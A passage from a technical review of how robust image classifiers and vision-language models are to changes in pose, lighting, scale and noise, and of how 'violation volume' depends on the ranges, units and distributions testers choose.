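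Two other ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, misclassified 99.9% and 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. The AlexNet figure is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. The result for YOLOv3, which finds and labels objects in a scene, is more informative. For the 13 objects it could be expected to recognize, YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, but only 19% of those that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence.

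Alcorn and colleagues then retrained AlexNet with 1,300 extra images of each object in fooling poses. At random poses of the same 30 objects, the median error fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. For seven new 3D models of the same kinds of object, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned those particular 3D models rather than how to recognise any jeep from below. They add that it may have used the grey background to tell renderings from photographs, which would leave it only 30 objects to tell apart. They suspect that many more 3D models would help, but no large public collection of sufficient quality existed.

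### Which poses a person could label

The 97% figure covers many poses that a driver would never see. By a rough calculation, the object is within 30 degrees of upright in only 4.4% of all the poses covered. A network that was right on these near-upright poses and wrong on all others would have an error rate of 95.6%.

Many pictures also show only part of the object, because only its centre has to stay inside the frame. An object half as wide and half as high as the frame is completely visible at just 25% of the allowed positions. In a second renderer that Alcorn and colleagues set up to match the first, the object's distance from the camera ranged from 2 to 30 units, so its width in the picture varied about fifteenfold. Inception-v3's correct answers were concentrated among the closer poses.

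Alcorn and colleagues write that the objects come from known classes and should get correct labels, but also that assigning a class to an arbitrary pose is an "ill-posed task". They show many misclassified pictures that a person would recognise, but do not measure how common such pictures are.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rendered 51 objects in random orientations and asked people to choose between two labels for each picture. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones that a leading network had misclassified. People chose correctly 98.9% of the time when they had unlimited time, and 69.8% when they saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds. An unusual orientation therefore seldom makes an object unrecognisable to people, though choosing between two labels is easier than naming the object unaided.

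Distance and cropping could still explain some of the errors, but not all of them. Alcorn and colleagues repeated their random search with three soccer balls, which look much the same from every side, and the error rates were only 4% to 5%. But a soccer ball is an easy case, since any visible part shows its pattern, while a close-up of a van's door could belong to several classes. Most of the 97% are probably real failures, but estimating the share would require people to label a sample of the same pictures.

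### Uniform angles do not give uniform orientations

The method of drawing the angles also introduces bias. Yaw and pitch fix the direction the object's front points, as longitude and latitude fix a place on a globe. Circles of latitude shrink towards the poles, so drawing latitudes uniformly puts too many points there. Drawing pitch uniformly therefore makes the front point almost straight up or down too often. *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2020) warns against this error.

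The uniform distribution over orientations is the one that stays the same when every object gets the same extra rotation. *Approximation to uniform distribution in SO(3)* (2019) gives its density as $\sin\theta/(8\pi^2)$ for a common set of three angles, where the middle angle $\theta$ runs from 0 to 180 degrees. For yaw $\alpha$, pitch $\beta$ and roll $\gamma$, the sine becomes a cosine, because pitch starts at the equator instead of the pole. With all three angles running through the full circle, as in the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, every orientation occurs twice and the density is

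$$\frac{|\cos\beta|}{16\pi^2}.$$

Drawing the angles uniformly gives every combination the same density, $1/(8\pi^3)$. The two methods differ most near a pitch of 90 degrees:

| Direction of the object's front | Uniform angles | Uniform orientations |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1° of straight up or down | 1.1% | 0.015% |
| Within 10° of straight up or down | 11.1% | 1.5% |
| Within 30° of straight up or down | 33.3% | 13.4% |
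| Within 30° of level | 33.3% | 50% |

Poses within 10 degrees of vertical thus count about seven times too much. Weighting each pose by $\tfrac{\pi}{2}|\cos\beta|$ corrects an existing sample. This weight is never more than 1.57, so correcting the draw could raise the median accuracy from 3.09% to at most 4.9%. The bias therefore doesn't explain the result. It could matter more for a network whose errors occur mainly on views from directly above or below.

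For a new sample, one can draw yaw and roll uniformly and the sine of the pitch uniformly between -1 and 1. *Fitting the grain orientation distribution of a polycrystalline material* (2022), a paper on metal crystals, states the equivalent rule for the other set of angles. Another correct method is to draw four numbers from a normal distribution, scale them to length 1 and use them as a *quaternion*, a four-number code for a rotation. Picking a random axis and then a uniform angle between 0 and 180 degrees favours small rotations. With this method, 17% of draws would turn the object by less than 30 degrees, compared with 0.75% under the uniform distribution.

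### Later networks and narrower ranges

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) kept 17 objects centred and turned them about one axis at a time. Across 38 networks, accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower on the turned objects than on upright ones. ResNet-50, an older design than most of the others, scored 93% on upright objects and therefore at least 47% on turned ones. This suggests that the wide range of poses accounts for much of the 97% error rate in the earlier experiment.

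The best network, an EfficientNet trained on 300 million images, did very well on rotations of the flat picture, which its training had included, but worse when the object itself turned. All the networks were weakest around 90 degrees, where an object often shows its end or its underside. Some of these errors are unavoidable because, as Abbas and Deny point out, a jeep seen from below could be any sort of car.

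When random rotations about all three axes were combined with changes of size, most networks' accuracy was close to the product of their accuracies under the rotations alone and the size changes alone, as it would be if the errors were independent.

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, limited six pose parameters to ranges in which people should still recognise the object. They started from ordinary photographs and used a generator to guess the hidden sides. At random poses, the errors in these experiments were:

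| Study | Poses | Tested | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcorn and colleagues | any orientation, distance and position | Inception-v3 | 97% (median object) |
| Abbas and Deny | any orientation, varied size, centred | best of 38 networks | 25% |
| Ruan and colleagues | limited rotation, shift and scaling | OpenCLIP | 37% |
| Ollikka and colleagues | unusual orientations, two labels to choose from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% |
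| | | GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| | | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.3% |
| | | people | 1.1% |

The differences between rows from separate studies reflect the poses and questions as well as the networks, but comparisons within the two-label test are fair. On that test, Gemini 1.5 Flash clearly beat the 67.1% average of five image classifiers and came close to human accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below that average, so newer or more general models were not always better.

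Ruan and colleagues also searched for the worst pose, which lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 62.6% at random poses to 18.0%. Some of these failures come from the generated images. OpenCLIP had recognised none of the generated pictures, but when they reproduced such poses with 12 real objects, it recognised 51.3% of the video frames. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about photographs fell from 75.4% to 56.3% at random poses and to 50.3% at poses chosen to fool a different network, so random poses were enough to cause most of the loss.

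### Lighting and camera motion

Networks may do poorly on strange poses only because their training photographs seldom show them. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, tested this by training networks on half a million renderings with random cameras and lights. Ten numbers describe the camera and eleven describe each of up to four lights, so a scene has between 21 and 54 parameters. On new random scenes with the same objects, the networks were right 58% to 82% of the time. The violating share was therefore well above zero even with dozens of parameters. The errors showed no clear pattern across camera positions.

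Madan and colleagues then searched for errors near scenes that the networks had labelled correctly. For a ResNet-18, they found a nearby camera setting that caused an error in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% of the parameter range. Including the quarter of scenes that it misclassified from the start, about 78% of all scenes were either misclassified already or close to an error. Changing only the lights caused an error in 42% of cases and took larger changes, averaging 6.52%. A transformer trained in the same way failed more often, in 85% of cases for the camera and 65% for the lights.

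Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, applied a similar search to vision-language models. They describe each light by its position $(x_i,y_i)$ in the picture, its intensity $I_i$ and its radius $r_i$, and its brightness at a point $z$ is

$$F_i(z)=I_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-(x_i,y_i)\rVert^2}{2r_i^2}\right).$$

A generator then redraws the photograph under the combined light. The worst lighting settings greatly reduced the performance of models such as LLaVA-1.6, but searching for them does not measure how common such settings are within the range.

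Proofs are easiest when no part of the scene can block another from view. If a camera moves in front of a flat surface, a formula called a *homography* gives the new position of every visible point, much as the rotation formula does for a flat picture. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses homographies to extend linear bounds like DeepG's to camera motion in three dimensions. The method exposed weaknesses in a network that classifies runways. A homography can't describe the whole picture of a solid object such as a truck, because a moving camera uncovers new surfaces.

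Camera position also affects robots that choose their movements from images. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports tests of a simulated robot with the camera placed every 5 degrees around it, from -90 to 90 degrees. At camera positions not used in training, a system based on the GR00T N1.7 model completed 28.4% of its tasks. With a method designed to handle changes of view, it completed 38.4%. Some of the remaining failures may have causes unrelated to the camera.

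### Vision-language models in 2026

For naming a single object, the failure share has fallen since 2018, at least when the object is centred and reasonably large. How far it has fallen over the original range is unclear, because the later experiments use easier poses. Current models still have trouble with tasks that require them to relate one view to another. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), people and models had to recognise a scene after a change of viewpoint:

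| | No change | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 45% | 50% | 15% | 45% |
| All models together | 61% | 32% | 21% | 15% | 23% |

Each percentage for a single model appears to rest on about 20 trials, so a difference of ten points between two models could easily be chance. The gap between people and models is much too large to be chance. But remembering a whole scene is harder than naming an object, and these accuracies cannot be converted into a violation volume for object labels.

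A model's answer to a fixed question can also change with the viewpoint. Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Lie Routing Vision Language Models for View-Robust 3D Understanding* that models may give inconsistent answers about the same object from different camera positions. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), models judge from pictures how far a task has progressed. Most did worse when the demonstration and the test picture came from different viewpoints, with especially large losses for small and medium-sized models.

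*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested whether twelve models could detect that an object had turned about its vertical axis. Their average accuracy was 87.8%, and the strongest were almost perfect. They did worse at estimating how far the object had turned. A linear classifier trained on the models' internal values estimated the rough angle much better than the models' own answers did, so part of the difficulty is that the models don't use all the information they have about the angle.

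## How the cases differ: ranges, units and distributions change the number

The six ways of measuring violation volume use different settings, weights and definitions of failure. The table describes one experiment for each: Engstrom and colleagues' grid, VeriVis's distinct images, ApproxLine's lines, Cohen and colleagues' split ranges, PRoA's random sampling, and Alcorn and colleagues' poses.

| Case | Parameters and range | Weighting | Violation | Result |
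|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | rotation up to 30°, shifts up to about 10% of the image | equal for all 775 grid points | wrong label | estimate |
| Every distinct image | rotation up to 2° | equal for all distinct images | changed label | exact count |
| Lengths along a line | position between two encoded faces | uniform along the line | changed attribute | sound bounds (exact with ExactLine) |
| Splitting the range | rotation up to 10° or 30° | none needed for a proof over the whole range | wrong label at any angle | sound bounds |
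| Random sampling | rotation up to 35° | random draws | large change in a class probability | estimate with stated confidence |
| 3D poses | any orientation, distance and position in view | uniform in each angle and coordinate | wrong label | estimate |

Percentages from different rows cannot be ranked. VGG-16 changed its label on 9% of the distinct images from rotations of up to 2 degrees, while the ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues was wrong at 32% of random rotations of up to 30 degrees. That network misclassified 24% of the photographs before rotation, so rotation raised its error rate by only eight percentage points, over a range 15 times as wide. VeriVis also gives every distinct image the same weight, although some cover far more angles than others. The rule for filling empty corners can also change a result by several points.

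For networks that output a number, the tolerance matters too. Pei and colleagues allowed a steering output to change by 0.1 without explaining what that would do to a car. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, instead derive the tolerance from the width of the lane. If a car with wheelbase $L$ drives at speed $v$ with a constant steering error for a time $T$, it drifts sideways by about $v^2T^2/2L$ times the error. With room $B$ on each side, the largest acceptable error in radians is therefore

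$$\delta=\frac{2LB}{v^2T^2}.$$

For their simulated car, this is about 0.84 degrees at 20 miles per hour with 0.67 metres to spare. At 40 miles per hour it would be a quarter of that, so the same network could have a much larger violation volume. The result also depends on $T$, which they fitted to driving on one simulated highway and reused on a second road.

### "Uniform" depends on the units

Suppose an image can shrink to half its size or grow to twice its size, and a network fails whenever the scale factor $s$ is below 0.7. The violation volume depends on which version of the setting has a uniform distribution:

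| Setting drawn uniformly | Violation volume |
|---|---|
| area, $s^2$ | 6% |
| scale factor, $s$ | 13% |
| logarithm, $\ln s$ | 24% |
| reciprocal, $1/s$ | 38% |

Each of these choices is defensible. For example, the reciprocal is natural for a camera moving away from an object, because the object's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance.

The general rule is the change of variables for probability densities. If $g(s)$ is uniform, and $g$ only rises or only falls between the limits $a$ and $b$, then $s$ has the density

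$$\rho(s)=\frac{|g'(s)|}{|g(b)-g(a)|}.$$

If the logarithm of a setting $s$ is uniform between $s=0.5$ and $s=2$, the density of $s$ is $1/(s\ln 4)$, which is four times as high at $s=0.5$ as at $s=2$. A linear change of units, such as from degrees to radians, keeps a uniform density uniform. A nonlinear change does not, but the share $V$ stays the same if the tester converts the density along with the settings. $V$ can change if the tester instead assumes the new setting is uniform.

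The choice of distribution can reverse a ranking. If a second network fails only above $s=1.6$, its violation volume is 27% with a uniform factor and 16% with a uniform logarithm. The first network has 13% and 24%, so it is better with a uniform factor and worse with a uniform logarithm.

Over a narrow range, choosing scaling factors uniformly or choosing their logarithms uniformly gives similar results. Wang, Xu and colleagues, whose GeoRobust program searches for the worst transformation, set the scaling range as 1 plus or minus a limit, for example 0.9 to 1.1. If a network failed only below 0.95, its violation volume would be 25% with uniform factors and 27% with uniform logarithms. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, instead measures exposure in photographic stops, where each stop doubles the light. Its limits for image contrast, 0.80 and 1.25,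 are also equally far from 1 on a logarithmic scale.

### When symmetry helps

For rotation in the plane, symmetry favours the uniform distribution over the full circle, because it is the only one that stays the same when every image is turned by any fixed extra angle. The same reasoning gives equal weight to equal angles within a smaller range, but it does not justify a particular limit such as 30 degrees. It also assumes that no orientation is special, whereas people usually hold cameras level. In three dimensions, the symmetric distribution is not uniform in yaw, pitch and roll.

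Shifting every brightness setting by the same amount changes any probability distribution over brightness, because the settings lie on an unlimited line. One could still give equal weight to equal intervals within chosen limits, which would make $b$ uniform for brightness alone and $\ln c$ uniform for contrast alone.

When both $c$ and $b$ vary in the unclipped transformation $cx+b$, even this weaker requirement gives two different densities. The symmetric density is proportional to $1/c^2$ if the extra change comes after the transformation and to $1/c$ if it comes before. Between $c=0.5$ and $c=2$, the first density falls by a factor of 16 and the second by a factor of 4. Clipping breaks the symmetry altogether, because a second change cannot restore detail that the first one removed.

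### Equal steps for human eyes

Settings can also be measured by how much they change what people see. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025), which presents a trained measure of image similarity, puts the just noticeable difference at 2.3 to 3.2 degrees for rotation and 5 to 7% of the image size for shifts. On this scale, Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of about ten times the just noticeable difference, but shifts of no more than twice that difference.

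Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, make the distribution uniform over *visual change*. This runs from 0 for the original image to 1 when an image-quality formula finds none of the original's visual information left. They transform images at random settings, group them by visual change $v$, and find the share $p(v)$ that keep their label. Their score is

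$$R=\int_0^1 p(v)\,dv,$$

so $1-R$ is the average violation volume under this distribution.

ImageNet-C is a benchmark that applies each kind of damage at five preset strengths. For random noise, these strengths covered only 44% of the visual-change scale and almost none of its lower half. One ResNet-50 network was more accurate than another on ImageNet-C but less accurate when all degrees of visual change counted equally. The quality formula that defines this scale works for noise, blur and brightness but not for geometric changes such as rotations.

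### Wider and narrower ranges

Widening a range makes the violation volume a weighted average of its values over the old and added parts. If a network fails only between 18 and 21 degrees, $V$ is 5% for angles from -30 to 30 degrees but 1.7% from -90 to 90, even though the network is the same. $V$ can also rise, as it did when Pei and colleagues widened the rotation range for a driving network.

Leaving out the middle of a range also tends to raise the share of changes that flip the output, because a network is least likely to fail at the mildest settings. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* changes exposure by 0.45 to 0.65 stops in either direction and rotates some medical images by 1.5 to 4 degrees. These ranges make sense for a test of visible changes, but they exclude the mildest ones.

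The widest ranges can change what the image shows, and the measure then penalises correct answers. Suppose people read a handwritten 6 as a 9 when it is turned by 120 to 240 degrees. Over the full circle, a network that agrees with people at every angle has a violation volume of 33%, while one that always answers "6" has a violation volume of zero.

*It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) defines a set of changes as *label-preserving* only if the correct answer stays correct under every change in it. For questions about images, whether a set qualifies depends on the question. Wani and colleagues make a partial exception for questions about spatial relations, because rotating or shifting the picture can alter the frame of reference.

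Researchers often choose the limits by eye. Engstrom and colleagues picked theirs to keep the images visually similar to the originals, but did not test this on people. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a tool for testing driver-assistance systems, uses a standard set of changes that its developers inspected by hand. They left out vertical flips and changes that remove the road.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) instead uses human labels and accepts a transformed image only if its label matches the original's. This worked for deciding whether a picture showed a car. For industrial pictures of parts such as insulators, ordinary labellers could reject unrealistic images but not reliably tell whether a crack was still visible, so experts had to check the rest. A range of transformations that leaves an insulator recognisable may be too wide for testing crack detection.

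### Ranges set by human recognition

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used human performance to limit the range. Their principle is that if a change does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect a network's either. They tested eight changes, including brightness, contrast, blur and artificial frost, but no rotations or shifts.

Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people images for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each image showed a car. For every kind of change, five people labelled each of 1,000 transformed images and their originals. Hu and colleagues then sorted the images by the amount of visual change and looked for two limits. The first is the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals, and the second is the point where their answers became significantly less consistent.

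The limits for ImageNet photographs were often generous:

| Change | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The paper's text gives slightly different brightness limits, 0.8 and 0.86. The large gap for contrast matters more, because a range that suits $E$ may be far too wide for $V$.

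The limits also depend on the number of participants. Human accuracy has no sharp cutoff. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) cites an experiment in which accuracy stayed high while objects were moderately covered, then fell towards chance. With more participants, an experiment can detect a smaller drop, so a limit based on statistical significance would tend to shrink. A fixed tolerance, such as a drop of two percentage points, would avoid this.

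Hu and colleagues then tested 13 networks within these limits, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. They also report that two networks ranked very differently on accuracy and consistency under JPEG compression, but some of these figures cannot be right. One network classified 99.3% of the original images correctly and gave 97.7% of the images the same label after compression. It should have been right on at least 97% of the compressed images, but the table gives 94.4%.

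### Taking the distribution from conditions of use

Human recognition can be used to limit the range of changes tested, but not to determine how often each setting occurs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their uniform distribution may not fit every application, since heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. Shen and colleagues suggest giving snow more weight for networks used in the Arctic.

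The main reply to the whole problem of units is therefore to take the distribution from the conditions in which people will use the network. If cameras on a production line tilt by measured amounts, those measurements determine the weight of each angle, in degrees or any other unit. The effect can be enormous. Suppose a network fails at every tilt of more than 20 degrees, and tilts never exceed 30 degrees:

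| Distribution of tilts | Violation volume |
|---|---|
| uniform | 33% |
| normal, standard deviation 10° | 4.3% |
| normal, standard deviation 5° | 0.006% |

Software engineers call the expected pattern of use an *operational profile*. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the network errs in each, and weight those error rates by the profile. This gives the probability that the network misclassifies an input in use, with a stated confidence. They demonstrated the method on simplified cases. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), they add that testers who ignore the profile are likely to waste effort on errors that users would hardly ever meet. That is a good reason not to count every failure equally, but rare failures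 that could kill someone are still worth looking for.

A new distribution of settings does not always require new tests. If a verifier has already determined which pieces of a range are safe, only the weights of the pieces change. Researchers can also reweight random samples by the ratio of each setting's new density to its old one. Reweighting fails for settings outside the old range, and it is unreliable if few samples fall where the new distribution puts most of its weight. A published average is not enough for either calculation, so studies should also report the error rate at each setting.

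Real conditions do not always match the settings of an image program. Ghalan and colleagues blend a clear picture with a foggy one from the same simulated camera, using a parameter $s$ from 0 to 1. An even blend, at $s = 0.5$, does not match half the fog density or any other single density, because fog hides distant objects more than near ones. They had first tried a physical formula with a fog-density setting, which produced pictures reasonably similar to the simulator's fog. But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's pictures, so even a correct distribution of fog densities could have given the wrong violation volume.

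### When nobody knows the distribution

Wang and colleagues object that testers seldom have enough evidence to specify a distribution. They propose *non-parametric probabilistic robustness*, the lowest probabilistic robustness under any distribution in an allowed set $\mathcal P$. In terms of errors, this means finding

$$E_{\mathcal P}(x)=\sup_{\rho\in\mathcal P}\Pr_{\theta\sim\rho}\big[f(T(x,\theta))\neq y\big].$$

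The result depends heavily on the set of distributions $\mathcal P$. If $\mathcal P$ contains every distribution, one of them can put all its weight on a single setting that fools the network, and the measure becomes worst-case robustness again. If $\mathcal P$ contains only one distribution, the measure is the ordinary $E$.

Their program searches for a damaging distribution of pixel noise:

1. A small network reads the features that the classifier computes for an image, and in some versions the true label too. It outputs the centres, spreads and weights of several normal distributions.
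2. The program draws noise from this mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and keeps it inside a pixel box.
3. Training adjusts the small network so that the noise reduces the true class's lead over its strongest rival.
4. The program then draws new noise for test images that the classifier labels correctly and counts the errors.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels, the error shares were:

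| Network | Uniform noise | Learned noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.8% | 23.7% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.2% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 6.6% | 25.5% | 100% |

ResNet-18 does best under uniform noise, but ResNet-50 does best under learned noise. The results under learned noise also distinguish the networks, while the results under the strongest attack do not.

However, the search can underestimate the worst-case error share. For ResNet-18, it found an error share of 26.8% with noise that did not depend on the image, but only 15.8% with noise that could. The second kind includes the first as a special case, so its true maximum must be at least as high, which means the search missed worse distributions. In a smaller test with a single normal distribution, the error share rose from 50% after 100 rounds of training to 66% after 500. Apart from sampling error, the search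 gives a lower limit on $E_{\mathcal P}$, but a safety case needs an upper limit.

The conclusion is also limited to noise inside the pixel box. Mild motion blur, which can fall outside the box, reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by about 26%, slightly more than the learned noise did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mixture's components could represent fog, blur or brightness changes, but they searched only over pixel noise.

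With one or two named settings, a tester could bound the violation volume without a learned search. In the camera example, if the tilts are normal with a standard deviation between 5 and 10 degrees, the violation volume is at most 4.3%. A simpler bound works for a distribution of any shape. If no setting is more than $k$ times as likely in use as under the tested distribution, the violation volume in use is at most $kV$. A network with $V=1\%$ under uniform angles would have at most 5% in use if no angle were more than five times as likely as under the uniform distribution.

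Either approach needs records from real use, such as tilts from a motion sensor or exposure values from the camera, together with the images, because settings and image contents are often related. Wang and colleagues point out that noise may be stronger in dark parts of a picture and that motion blur may depend on an object's speed. Brightness and contrast may also fall together at dusk, which separate records of each would not show.

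The records must also cover rare conditions. If none of 4,600 independent pictures has a tilt above 20 degrees, we can be 99% confident that such tilts make up less than 0.1% of use. But 4,600 frames from one afternoon's drive are far from independent, so this bound doesn't apply to them, and they cover only one season.

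## What a small violation volume leaves out

A network with a violation volume of 0.1% keeps its output at 999 of every 1,000 random settings, but it may still be unsafe. $V$ is only the chance that one random setting from one family of changes flips the output, and it weights every flip equally, however much harm the flip does.

### An attacker needs only one setting

The width of the largest violating region matters as well as the total violation volume $V$. Suppose the allowed angles run from -30 to 30 degrees and the output changes only between 12.00 and 12.06 degrees, so $V=0.1\%$. Someone who uploads an image file can rotate it by exactly 12.03 degrees and succeed every time. If they have to tilt a real camera instead, and the tilt is equally likely to land anywhere within half a degree of the target, each attempt has a 6% chance of success, and 50 independent attempts have about a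 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten violating regions of 0.006 degrees each, spread far apart, would have the same $V$, but an attempt on any one of them would succeed only 0.6% of the time.

The gap between random and deliberately chosen changes is widest for pixel noise. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on training methods, a CIFAR-10 network trained on random noise had an average $V$ of 0.9%, but it misclassified every test image under the strongest attack. A network trained on attacked images had an average $V$ of 0.4% and classified 46.3% of images correctly under the same attack. The measured worst-case accuracy also depends on how well the attack searches for harmful changes. A network trained with extra weight on the largest random errors classified 41.8% of images correctly under one attack and none under a stronger one.

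When only one or two named settings vary, testers can split the range into pieces and check each one with a verifier instead of relying on a skilled search. This gives both the worst-case result and bounds on $V$, so there is little reason to publish only one of them. The positions of the unproved pieces also show how wide a violating region could be.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues that worst-case training is overly conservative and that tolerating a small share of failures balances robustness and accuracy better. That is a good argument for training on $V$ when nobody chooses the rotation, shift or lighting, but it doesn't justify leaving the worst case out of the results.

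Exhaustive search becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) shone a simulated spotlight on a robot's workspace and varied six settings: three for colour, plus intensity, height and beam angle. They therefore used a guided search of 300 trials instead of a full grid. The robot ran on SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. On one set of tasks, it succeeded in 81.2% of runs in normal light and in 15.4% when every run had a new random spotlight. Under the setting the search found, it failed in all 500 runs. Such a search can prove that a bad setting exists, but one may still exist if the search finds nothing.

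### Failures outside the chosen family

A network with a violation volume of zero under rotation may still fail when there is fog or blur, or when an object hides part of the scene. It may also have a planted trigger. For example, someone could tamper with the training data so that the network outputs "speed limit" whenever a small yellow square appears on a road sign. Rotating or brightening a clean photograph never adds such a square, so even testing every setting would miss the problem. Testers can add fog and blur as further settings, but they can't add a trigger they don't know about.

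Robustness to one family might still carry over to others. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured this for a CIFAR-10 network trained only on pixel attacks of limited Euclidean length. They also trained a second version with a penalty on how far an attack moves the class scores. If $h(x)$ is the list of scores for the image $x$, and $x'$ is an attacked version of it, the penalty is the average over the $m$ training images of the largest such movement:

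$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max_{x'}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2.$$

| Tested on | Accuracy without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| Pixel attacks of the kind used in training | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| Attacks in a pixel box | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| Recolouring | 44.9% | 65.5% |
| Spatial distortion | 2.1% | 48.2% |
| Worst of the four attacks for each image | 1.2% | 31.3% |

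Almost no robustness carried over to spatial distortion without the penalty. Adding it let the network classify nearly half the distorted images correctly, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points and doubled the training time. This is the best evidence that transfer is possible. Dai and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem showing that the difference in average error between two kinds of attack is limited by how far each of them moves the scores. Training against one kind controls only how far that kind moves them, so the theorem allows transfer but doesn't guarantee it.

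The improvement also shrinks as the number of families grows. In a separate test with a weaker penalty, Dai and colleagues added snow, JPEG compression and six other families, for twelve in all. With the penalty, the network was right on 5.9% of images under the worst of the twelve, compared with 0.1% without it.

Spatial distortion bends different parts of an image separately, so it can change an image in far more ways than a rotation can. Engstrom and colleagues tested plain rotations and shifts directly, and found that training against pixel attacks gave little or no protection.

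Robustness to some families of changes conflicts with robustness to others. Xie, He and Fang (2026) explain in *TaFD* why this happens for pixel attacks and colour changes. Let $g$ be the vector of how strongly the network's error reacts to each pixel value. A small pixel change of Euclidean length $r$ can raise the error by about $r\lVert g\rVert$, so robustness to such changes requires a short $g$. But the network must also react to the direction $u$ that distinguishes the classes. If $g\cdot u$ must be at least $C$, the shortest possible $g$ has length $C/\lVert u\rVert$.

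A network that ignores colour needs a $g$ at right angles to every colour change, so it can use only the part of $u$ that lies outside the colour directions. If $u$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with those directions, then

$$\lVert g\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{C}{\lVert u\rVert\,\sin\alpha}.$$

At 90 degrees, ignoring colour does not raise the minimum. At 30 degrees, it doubles the minimum, and small pixel changes can have twice the effect. At zero degrees, colour is the only clue, so the network cannot ignore it. The argument covers only small changes, and a real network may be far above the minimum for other reasons.

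The conflict appears in practice when networks train on both kinds of attack. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Xie and colleagues found that a network trained with one method classified 25.5% of images correctly under pixel attacks but only 2.9% under recolouring. With another method, the figures were 4.7% and 30.3%. Their own method predicts which kind of change an image contains and sends the image to a specialised part of the network. It reached 13.6% and 37.4%, a better balance but well short of the best result against pixel attacks. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) had earlier reported a similar result for pixel and spatial changes, with its best joint method failing to match specialised networks in most settings.

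There is less evidence on the question that matters most here, which is whether robustness to named transformations carries over to other changes. *TSS* reports that its classifiers, built to withstand changes such as rotation and brightening, also did much better on standard sets of corrupted images they had not trained on. Its method for rotation adds random noise to the pixels, which may explain part of the gain. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) warns that training on a fixed list of corruptions can overfit to those types. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found a mixed result. Networks fine-tuned on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns coped with new patterns but did worse with new colours. Training with random patterns and two colour schemes helped most.

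The practical response is to test many families of image change. *DecisionRobust* (2026) found that combining several types of change fooled all five of its models more often than any single type did, so each type exposes some failures that the others don't. Testing many families also better predicts robustness in real use. Earlier work reviewed in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found that robustness to artificial corruptions is only weakly related to robustness to natural changes in the data, but much more strongly related when the tests cover a broad range of corruptions.

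### One minute of video

A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 1,800 frames in a minute. If $V=0.001$ for every frame and each frame gets a new, independent setting, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-0.999^{1800}\approx 83\%.$$

A camera with a fixed tilt behaves quite differently. If the scene stays the same, the network fails on all 1,800 frames or on none, and the chance of a bad tilt is 0.1%. The following cases all have the same $V$, and all average 1.8 failures per minute:

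| How the setting changes | Chance of any failure in the minute | Average number of failures when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for the whole minute | 0.1% | 1,800 |
| New random setting every second | 5.8% | 31 |
| New random setting every frame | 83% | 2.2 |
| One steady sweep through the range | 100% | 1.8 |

$V$ cannot tell these cases apart because it is the probability of failure for a single draw. It determines the average number of failures but not how they cluster. For $n$ frames with the same $V$, all one can say about the probability $P$ of at least one failure is

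$$V\ \le\ P\ \le\ \min(1,\,nV),$$

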